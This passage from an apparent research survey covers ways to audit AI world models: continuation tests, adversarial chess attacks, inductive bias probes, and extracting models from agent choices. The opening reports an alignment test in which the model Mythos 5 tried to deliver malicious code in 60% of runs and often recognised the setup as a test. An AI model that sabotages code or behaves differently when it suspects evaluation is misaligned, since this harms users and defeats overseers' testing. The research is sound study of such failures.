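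Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified the task as an alignment test 45% of the time. It tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests.

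## Can tests of behaviour show whether a world model is correct?

Järviniemi and colleagues judged Mythos 5 by what it did and wrote, as any auditor without access to a model's activations would have to. An auditor can test a world model this way by checking whether the model's outputs obey the rules of its environment. Researchers have developed such tests on games, street maps and simulated planets, where they know the rules.

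### Why a legal next step is weak evidence

The simplest test is to count how often a model's next step is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a made-up game to show how misleading this can be. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and the only rule is that nobody can add to a full column. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

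Suppose that in a game where players drop discs into columns, one column has three free spaces in one position and five in another, and every other column is nearly empty. The same next moves are legal in both positions, so testing a single move can't show whether a model distinguishes them. Testing four consecutive moves in that column can, because the fourth is legal in only one of the positions. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with a finite number of states, implies that some sequence of actions will always separate two states that really differ, but the sequence may have to be long.

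Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model correctly predicts every next step after every possible sequence, it has learned the correct rules. But a model may predict nearly every next step correctly and still have learned almost nothing about the rules.

A model can also get a high average score because most steps in a test are easy. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on simulating an environment's response to an action. With reasoning switched on, they gave the right configuration 99–100% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 19–25% of the time when it changed something. Their overall scores were 39–43.5%, which implies that about three quarters of the actions changed something. If three quarters had changed nothing instead, the same models would have scored about 80%.

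Testing longer sequences can reveal errors that testing single steps misses. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of real chess games and asked it to write out the resulting board. They then drew random four-move sequences that were legal on GPT-4o's board and checked what share were also legal on the real board. That share fell from about 60% after five moves of the game to 1.5% after 50, while the probability of a legal next move stayed close to one. However, a model could keep track of the pieces and still fail to write out the board correctly.

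### Same state, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues (2024) replace the single-step test with two tests of whole continuations. A language model gives every token some probability, so they count the model as allowing a continuation if it gives each of the continuation's tokens a probability above 1%.

The first test, sequence compression, uses pairs of different sequences that lead to the same state. The rules allow the same continuations after both sequences, so the model should too. For each pair, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model allowed after one sequence, and the model failed if it did not allow all of them after the other.

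The second test, sequence distinction, uses sequences *s₁* and *s₂* that lead to different states, *q₁* and *q₂*. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that the rules allow from *q₁* but not from *q₂*, and let *B̂* be the set of shortest continuations that the model allows after *s₁* but not after *s₂*. The two scores are

recall = (number in *B* that the model allows after *s₁* but not *s₂*) / (number in *B*)

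precision = (number in *B̂* that the rules allow from *q₁* but not *q₂*) / (number in *B̂*)

Suppose ten continuations separate two positions. If the model gets four of them right and also makes one distinction that isn't in the rules, its recall is 4/10 and its precision is 4/5. The random program in the disc game treats all sequences alike, so it would pass every compression test but have a recall of zero.

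### Taxi routes through Manhattan

To try these tests, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on driving directions. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "East, North". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

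All three models seemed to have learned the city's layout. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
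| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the first model's turns with other legal turns to simulate detours, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

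Even so, when the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. They had used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes after adding errors at the model's error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random.

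The compression score is harder to interpret because the test is very strict. Suppose the 30 continuations contain 30 turns each, and each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of falling just below the 1% threshold after the second sequence. The model would then fail the test 59% of the time, even if its probabilities after the two sequences were almost identical. The results also depend on the threshold. When the researchers lowered it to 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression, with a distinction precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.97. A threshold of one in a million raised compression to 0.99 but cut recall to 0.11. No threshold they tried gave perfect scores, but the model's world model looks much better at 0.01% than at 1%.

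The detour results don't depend on a threshold and support the same ranking of the models, so they are probably the better evidence that the models trained on shortest routes had learned something narrower than a map.

### Othello and seating puzzles

The researchers also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT, the model whose internal record of the board other researchers had read and edited. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of each version's moves with random legal ones, the championship version played only 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the random-game version.

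Models trained on good play seem to learn less about the rules than models trained on random play. But their low scores are ambiguous, as are the output probabilities of the planners that Emami and colleagues trained on optimal plans. A model trained on championship games may give a legal move a probability below 1% because the move is bad, and the tests would count that as a mistake about the rules. An illegal move after a detour, however, is a mistake on any interpretation.

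The researchers tested language models with puzzles in which three people sit in three seats and each statement narrows down who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fully determined the seating. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often judged a further statement consistent with one set and not the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight models tested scored 0.53.

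This test is also strict, because a model had to give matching answers on all five sampled statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would also score about 0.21. The result might therefore reflect unreliable reasoning more than an incoherent picture of the seats. The difference may not matter much to someone relying on the answers, but it affects what would fix the problem.

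### Chess games designed to cause mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the move the model would actually make. Let *W*(*s*) be the set of legal moves after a sequence *s*, and *m*(*s*) the model's move. The model is sound if

*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every legal sequence *s* after which some move is legal

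A sound model never breaks the rules, whatever legal sequence comes before. It doesn't have to be able to produce every legal move, because learning a set of rules completely from examples alone is impossible in general, even for fairly simple kinds of rules.

No number of legal moves can prove that a model is sound, because a single illegal move would show that it isn't. The researchers therefore looked for illegal moves as efficiently as they could. They trained 24 small transformers on chess, using six sets of games and four training methods, and had an attacker play White against each one. The attacker made only legal moves and won if the model replied with an illegal move or declared the game over when it wasn't.

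The strongest attack looks one move ahead. For each legal move *a*, it finds the illegal reply *b* to which the model gives the highest probability, and it plays the *a* for which that probability is greatest:

a* = argmax over legal *a* of [ max over illegal *b* of M(*b* | *s*, *a*) ]

None of the 24 models was sound. This includes the model trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games, although 99.86% of its moves in unseen games were legal.

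| How White chose its moves | Games in which the model broke the rules |
|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97% |
| At random | 67% |
| To make a board probe as wrong as possible | 54% |
| The legal move the model thought least likely | 52% |
| The legal move the model thought most likely | 17% |

In the last row, White is in effect the model with its illegal moves corrected. The gap between 17% and 97% reflects the difference between positions the model tends to reach by itself and positions chosen to expose its errors. An auditor who only watched the model play would have had a much better impression of it than one who also tested it on the chosen positions.

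The 97% covers two kinds of failure. The attack produced an illegal move in about 45% of games and a false ending in about 50%. Declaring the game over too early breaks the rules, but it could come from a poor understanding of when games end rather than from losing track of the pieces.

Models trained on human games seemed much safer when each game started from an opening in the training data. The strongest attack then succeeded only about 38% of the time against the model trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess. When games started with 60 random legal moves instead, the attack succeeded 86% of the time. The model had apparently learned to stay in familiar positions, where it rarely made mistakes.

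The researchers also tried teaching the rules more directly, by training models to predict the full set of legal moves at each step. The model trained this way on the 10 million random games lasted an average of 81 moves against the strongest attack, up from 52. However, many of the models trained this way became very unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in training. The rules of chess don't change at move 150, so the models can't have been relying only on a record of the board. A second set of models, using a different transformer design called LLaMA, was also unsound.

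### A board probe that made a poor guide

The probe-based attack chose moves to maximise a linear probe's error in decoding the board. If the model used the board state that the probe decoded, these moves should also have caused errors in the model. Yet the attack succeeded in only 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves.

The breakdown of the results makes the comparison less clear. The probe-guided attack produced illegal moves in 13% of games and random moves did so in 9%, so by that measure the probe helped slightly. But the breakdown is hard to rely on because it accounts for only 26 of the 67 percentage points for random moves.

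Other results point more clearly to a weak connection. When the probe-guided attack produced an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 14% of the time, so the probe's board was usually good enough to rule it out. Training some models together with their probes made the probes almost perfectly accurate, but the strongest attack still succeeded 98% of the time against the model trained this way on the 10 million random games.

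So the board was present in the activations, but the model does not seem to have used what the probe read to choose its moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that such probes have only a limited causal connection to the models' predictions. This conclusion fits their own probes well, but those probes read only the last layer, where the next token is largely determined. The chess models might still use a record of the board in earlier layers, as Othello-GPT does, but the researchers did not test this by intervention.

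### What a model infers from a few examples

Both of these tests examine a model doing the task it was trained for. But people often adapt trained models to new tasks, and what a model has learned about the world should affect how it generalises to them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called the inductive bias probe. Unlike a probe in the usual sense, it doesn't read the model's activations.

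The researchers choose a world model to test for and make a small data set whose answers depend only on the state in that world model. They fine-tune the AI model on it and record its predictions for new inputs, then start again with different answers. For example, an agent moves left and right along a line with five positions. The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tune the AI model on 100 sequences of moves, each paired with the label of its final position. If the AI model bases its predictions on position, it should give the same label to "right" and "right, right, left", which end in the same place.

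With *m_D* as the model after fine-tuning on data set *D*, the two scores are

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | *x* and *x′* lead to the same state )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | *x* and *x′* lead to different states )

R-IB measures whether the model treats inputs that share a state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different states. Even a perfect model would give two different positions the same label half the time, because the labels are random. The researchers therefore rescale both measures so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

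The inductive bias probe doesn't depend on how the model encodes the state, whereas the linear probes for Othello-GPT worked only with the right labels. To use the inductive bias probe, researchers only need to know whether two sequences lead to the same state.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

For this paper's best-known result, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of coordinates. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

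They then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned it on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of that state. Its predictions were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

A second experiment used the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

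F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After fine-tuning the model to predict the size of this force, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

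As a check, they gave the true state to a simple predictor that averages the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible and the search worked.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

However, symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that are mostly noise, so the individual formulas may mean little. The experiment shows that no single simple law fits the transformer's force predictions, but not that the transformer contains five separate laws.

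### Kepler's model or Newton's?

A model can also fail this test because it has learned a different but reasonable world model. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received its coordinates. The original researchers had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Neighbouring bins therefore began training with unrelated embeddings, and the model had to learn from data which bins were close together. In the released model, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its embedding with an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

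Liu and colleagues instead gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model used. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less accurately.

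The physics suggests why. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where *a* is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. A model that sees only two positions can continue the straight line between them, but to get the curve right it has to add a term proportional to the force. A model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The models with more context also predicted more accurately, so ordinary training gives them little reason to compute forces.

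This evidence comes from linear probes on a simplified version of the task, so it shows which quantities were present but not which ones the models used. The original model's force predictions were also still wrong. But the evidence does limit what an auditor can infer from a low score. A model that relied on an ellipse would describe a planet's orbit correctly and still do badly in a test for Newtonian mechanics.

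Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a world model that someone has specified in advance. They call for methods that automatically construct the AI model's own world model. Other researchers have attempted this by studying the choices an agent makes when given different goals.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues had a good candidate for what the Othello models had learned instead. They tested five kinds of network, and all of them made legal moves more than 99% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, so it often failed to distinguish between boards.

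Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves. The researchers therefore split the D-IB score according to whether they did.

| Network | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was more likely to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal moves. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to write out the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the board it wrote frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

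One would expect this from training on next moves, especially in a transformer, which can look back at the full list of moves at the following step. But part of the gap might arise because boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too. The researchers don't report how an untrained network would have scored on the same split.

The researchers did test untrained networks on the overall scores. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 on R-IB and 0.84 on D-IB, so training on Othello left the first score about the same and lowered the second. But training helped with new tasks that depended on the board. When the researchers fine-tuned transformers to say which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Networks with better inductive bias scores tended to do better on such tasks, with correlations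 from 0.46 to 0.97, but the scores evidently don't measure everything a network gains from training.

The Othello scores also come from a narrow set of positions. The researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all led to the same board, along with the shorter sequences within them, so that the networks could not succeed just by matching games that contained the same moves in a different order. The results may not apply to the middle of the game, which provides most of the evidence for Othello-GPT's internal board.

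### Do the results apply to frontier models?

The orbit model was trained only on coordinates, while a frontier language model has been trained on physics textbooks and can reason in writing before it answers. These differences are a fair reason not to use error rates from small models trained on one domain as estimates for a chat assistant. They matter less to the methodological point, since making a model larger doesn't turn a high score on next-step prediction into proof of a correct world model.

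Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, along with the size of the force at ten of those positions, and asked it to fill in the rest without telling it that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law for any of the three models.

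The models had enough information to succeed. The masses are constant within a solar system, so the force times the squared distance from the sun should be constant too. This product is about 0.0212 for two of the points in the researchers' sample prompt. A person who thought of gravity could have checked whether it fit in a minute. But the test measures whether a model applies the law without being told to, so a model that has learned the law could still fail. The test was also too small to support the two inductive bias scores, and all three models are now well behind the most capable ones.

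Later work has tested whether language models can learn a new environment from their prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on an invisible grid and showed models a long random walk across it. In four open models, the activations came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words closer together. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it, and asked them to apply it to a new word.

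The open models reached only about 40% accuracy even on the smaller grid, which had 16 words. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't their main difficulty. They had encoded the grid but largely couldn't use it for a new purpose. Frontier reasoning models did better, though not reliably.

Training on an environment's transitions can greatly improve a model's predictions. *From Word to World* (2025) tested how well models predict the next state of several text-based environments. On SciWorld, which simulates simple science experiments, three examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 57% to 73%, and open models fine-tuned on the environment's transitions reached 98%. In a simulated web shop, where possible states are much more varied, a few examples raised accuracy only to the mid-50s. These scores are again for single steps, and the taxi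 models scored even higher on their own single-step test. To find out whether the fine-tuned models had learned the environment's rules, someone would have to test them on detours or on sequences chosen to make them fail.

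## Can a world model be reconstructed from an agent's choices?

An auditor who has no particular world model to test for can infer one from an agent's choices. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that this is possible for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They use "world model" in the stronger sense, meaning a record of how likely each action is to lead to each new state. Their theorem varies the agent's goals, whereas an earlier one by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, varied the environment and showed that an agent able to cope with enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

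### The environment and the goals

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*, which the auditor wants to recover. The agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. This last condition excludes many environments, because an agent can't undo sending an email or deleting a file.

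A goal consists of simple parts, such as taking a certain action now, reaching a certain state at the next step, or reaching it eventually. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of parts the agent must complete in order. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 50% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. When this holds for goals up to depth *n*, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

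|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The auditor doesn't need the agent's activations, and the same procedure works whatever the agent's design.

### Finding where the choice flips

Suppose a drawer sticks, so that a pull opens it with probability 0.3. An auditor who doesn't know this number gives the agent a goal with two options. In both, the agent must pull the closed drawer 50 times, shutting it whenever it opens. The first option succeeds if the drawer opens at most *k* times, and the second if it opens more than *k* times. Each option begins with a different action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice.

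The agent can't influence how often the drawer opens, so it can only pick the more likely option. The auditor starts with *k* at zero and raises it until the agent's choice changes.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 32.8% | 67.2% | More than *k* |
| 14 | 44.7% | 55.3% | More than *k* |
| 15 | 56.9% | 43.1% | At most *k* |
| 16 | 68.4% | 31.6% | At most *k* |

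A perfect agent's choice flips at 15, and 15/50 gives the right probability, 0.3.

An imperfect agent may flip early or late. With a δ of 0.1, it may choose the worse option only if that option is at least 90% as likely as the better one. No row in the table meets this condition, so the flip still comes at 15. With a δ of 0.3, the agent may choose either option when *k* is 14 or 15, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.32.

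A goal with 50 pulls has a depth of 101, because each pull adds two parts and the opening action adds one. The auditor needs only the agent's first move, so nobody has to pull the drawer. If the auditor halves the range of *k* with each question, about six questions are enough to find where the agent's choice flips.

### Rare transitions

With a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1, the theorem guarantees an estimate of a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.075:

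√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (100 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.075

For a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself.

| True probability | Largest error, depth 101 | Depth 1,001 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Rare transitions are hard to detect from an agent's choices. If a pull opens the drawer only 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that it never opens in 50 pulls. A perfect agent would choose "at most zero" straight away, just as it would if the drawer could never open. The same is true for any probability below about 1.4%, so these choices don't show whether the agent considers the transition rare or impossible. To guarantee that an estimate of a 1% probability is within a tenth of the true value, the auditor would need goals about 22,000 parts deep. This gap is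 serious if the rare outcome is, say, a command wiping a disk.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not how likely. If it pulls the drawer instead of pushing it, pulling might work 90% of the time and pushing 20%, or the figures might be 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limit on any single probability, even if the agent is optimal. This is because the same choices would also be optimal if every action had the same effects, whatever those were. Longer goals are more informative because the auditor can vary *k* and so measure one probability against a known scale.

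An agent's choices in pursuit of a single long-term goal also reveal little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that someone with no prior knowledge of the environment would learn *N* log₂ *m* bits about it from an agent's optimal policy, its complete set of choices, for one reward. Here *N* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

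### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a random environment of that size. In this version, the agent chooses between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. Each agent had learned about the environment from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee.

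| Goal depth setting | Average error after 500 steps of experience | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the experienced agents. Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 barely improved accuracy, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

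The paper gives no baseline for these errors, but guessing a probability of zero for every outcome can serve as one. The paper states that the average covers all 20 outcomes of each action. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the zero guess would have an average error of 0.05. At most five outcomes of each action were possible, and if the average covers only those, the same guess would have an error of at least 0.2. The average seems more likely to cover only the possible outcomes, since otherwise the inexperienced agents' models would be much worse than a guess of zero.

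These agents also planned with explicit models they had learned, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one. The claim that agents without an explicit model must still contain a world model rests on the theorem.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that an agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, which language models usually don't. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that choose partly at random. With *t* trials and L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

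√(2P(1 − P)L/t) + 2L/(3t) + 1/t

For 50 trials, a δ of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, this gives about 0.12 instead of 0.075. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that answered every question by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The goal "exactly 15 openings in 50 pulls", written out formally, is a list of more than two trillion alternatives, one for each possible order. Goals that offer only two runs, like those in the experiment, are enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*. But they require the agent to compare tiny probabilities. For the sticky drawer, it must recognise that 50 failures in a row (one chance in 56 million) are less likely than 14 openings in a row (one in 21 million) but more likely than 15. Success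 at such goals is so rare that nobody could confirm an agent was good at them by watching how often it succeeded.

The extension to environments the agent can't fully observe is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same, because after its first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such an environment could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of how observations change, which is closer to what an auditor of a real agent could use. They assume the environment can be reset so that the auditor can repeat the same history.

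### Can a real agent keep its failure rate low?

The error bound lets an auditor reach any desired accuracy by using deep enough goals, but only if the failure rate δ stays the same as the goals get deeper. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can't for an agent that is less than optimal and chooses based only on its goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal.

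Suppose an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to complete each part of a goal. At depth 101, it is only 36% as likely to complete the whole goal, so δ is 0.64 and the error bound for a probability of 0.5 is 0.12. At depth 1,001, the formula gives 3.4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. For this agent, the guarantee is tightest at a depth of about 100.

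Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. For certified transitions, they prove a tighter bound when δ is small. In one comparison at depth 100, their bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original. In a 625-state maze, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper.

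However, issuing a certificate requires the true probability or a good estimate of it. An auditor can therefore use the method to check an agent's knowledge of a simulator, but not to find out whether the agent is right about something the auditor doesn't know. Lu and colleagues make no claims about transitions that aren't certified, because a failure could come from a wrong model or from bad planning. They also show that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

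### Information without a mechanism

The theorem establishes that an agent's policy contains the transition probabilities, but not where the agent stores them or whether it consults them. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose an agent looked up its answers to the drawer questions in a table. Researchers could recover the probability 0.3 from the table, because the answers would change at the fifteenth opening, but no entry would represent 0.3 and the agent would never calculate it. A table covering every goal and history would be impossibly large, so a real agent has to compress it, and an internal model is one plausible way to do that. Researchers would still need to examine and edit the agent's activations to find out whether it has one.

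The theorem is badly suited to finding an agent's mistakes, which are usually what an auditor wants to know about. It assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the model it returns must be nearly correct. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure returns the agent's own model, mistakes included, if the agent does well according to that model. An agent that wrongly expected the drawer to open half the time would then flip at 25. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which an auditor might have hoped to establish.

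### Using an agent's value estimates

Some agents estimate the future reward from each action, and an auditor who can see these estimates has more to work with than choices. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from the standard equation that relates an action's value *Q* to the values *V* of the states it might lead to:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

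Here *r* is the reward for reaching a state and γ discounts later rewards. Reinforcement learning normally finds values that fit the environment, but Letcher and colleagues hold the values fixed and look for the probabilities that fit them.

One goal may not be enough to reconstruct the world model, because different environments can produce the same values. In a maze, for instance, we can tell from the values whether a move brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which of two equally distant squares it leads to. Each further goal adds an equation for the same unknown probabilities. In a small environment of four connected rooms, one goal was enough when each move had only one possible outcome, but the most random version required 20 goals.

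Letcher and colleagues recovered accurate dynamics for a simulated robot arm from an agent trained on only four goals, all about position. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model could reach specific speeds almost optimally. Agents that performed better also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. An auditor should check that the agent acts on its value estimates, because in the CoinRun experiments the part of the agent that estimated reward had learned a different goal from the part that chose its moves.

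### Attempts on language-model agents

Researchers don't yet seem to have extracted a world model from a language-model agent's choices in this way. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in theory. Its version of the theorem covers only the actions that an agent can reliably carry out, and it allows the agent to do badly on a small share of goals. In the experiments, though, the researchers prompted a language model to predict what would happen when a robot arm moved blocks, instead of inferring the model's predictions from its choices. Restricting the predictions to feasible actions made planning more efficient.

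A language-model agent may also pursue things that are not part of its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one in simple grid worlds. The agent succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and when it had a choice of two paths, it favoured the one with the key. An auditor who assumed that the agent's only goal was to reach the exit might conclude that its model of the layout was wrong.

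### Goals and beliefs together

In CoinRun, an agent's running past the coin doesn't by itself show whether its goal was to reach the end of the level, or to get the coin, which it predicted would be there. According to Richens and colleagues, any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can determine the third, given suitable assumptions. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and their procedure finds the environment. An auditor who has only the policy is missing both the goal and the environment.

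Suppose an agent would choose a gamble over any guaranteed reward below 1.2. It may think the gamble gives it a 60% chance of winning something it values at 2, or a 12% chance of winning something it values at 10. Both have an expected value of 1.2, so no choice between this gamble and a guaranteed reward would distinguish them.

Observing the agent in more situations sometimes helps. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that when an experimenter can design the environments, a small number of them can reveal an agent's rewards, apart from harmless differences such as the choice of units. That result depends on knowing how the agent turns its goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without assumptions about the agent's planning,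 its behaviour doesn't determine its rewards, even across many tasks. For example, an agent that always maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that always minimises the opposite reward. According to the paper, preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

An agent's beliefs are easier to infer from its choices when its goal is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players, who we can safely assume want to win. The researchers could use the directions of the players' serves to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

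The extraction procedure relies on the same kind of assumption, since the auditor sets the goal and expects the agent to adopt it. An agent with other aims could flip at 25 when asked about the sticky drawer, and the auditor would record a probability of 0.5. That choice would serve the stated goal very poorly, but an auditor who didn't already know the true probability couldn't tell.

An auditor may still be able to predict some behaviour without separating goals from beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain about its world model. In the gambling example, both explanations predict that the agent will accept a guaranteed reward of 1.5. Their predictions differ if the agent learns that the true chance of winning is 30%. The gamble would then be worth 0.6 to the agent under the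 first explanation and 3 under the second, so the agent would still prefer it to a guaranteed reward of 1 only under the second.

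## Is a world model easier to audit when it is a separate component?

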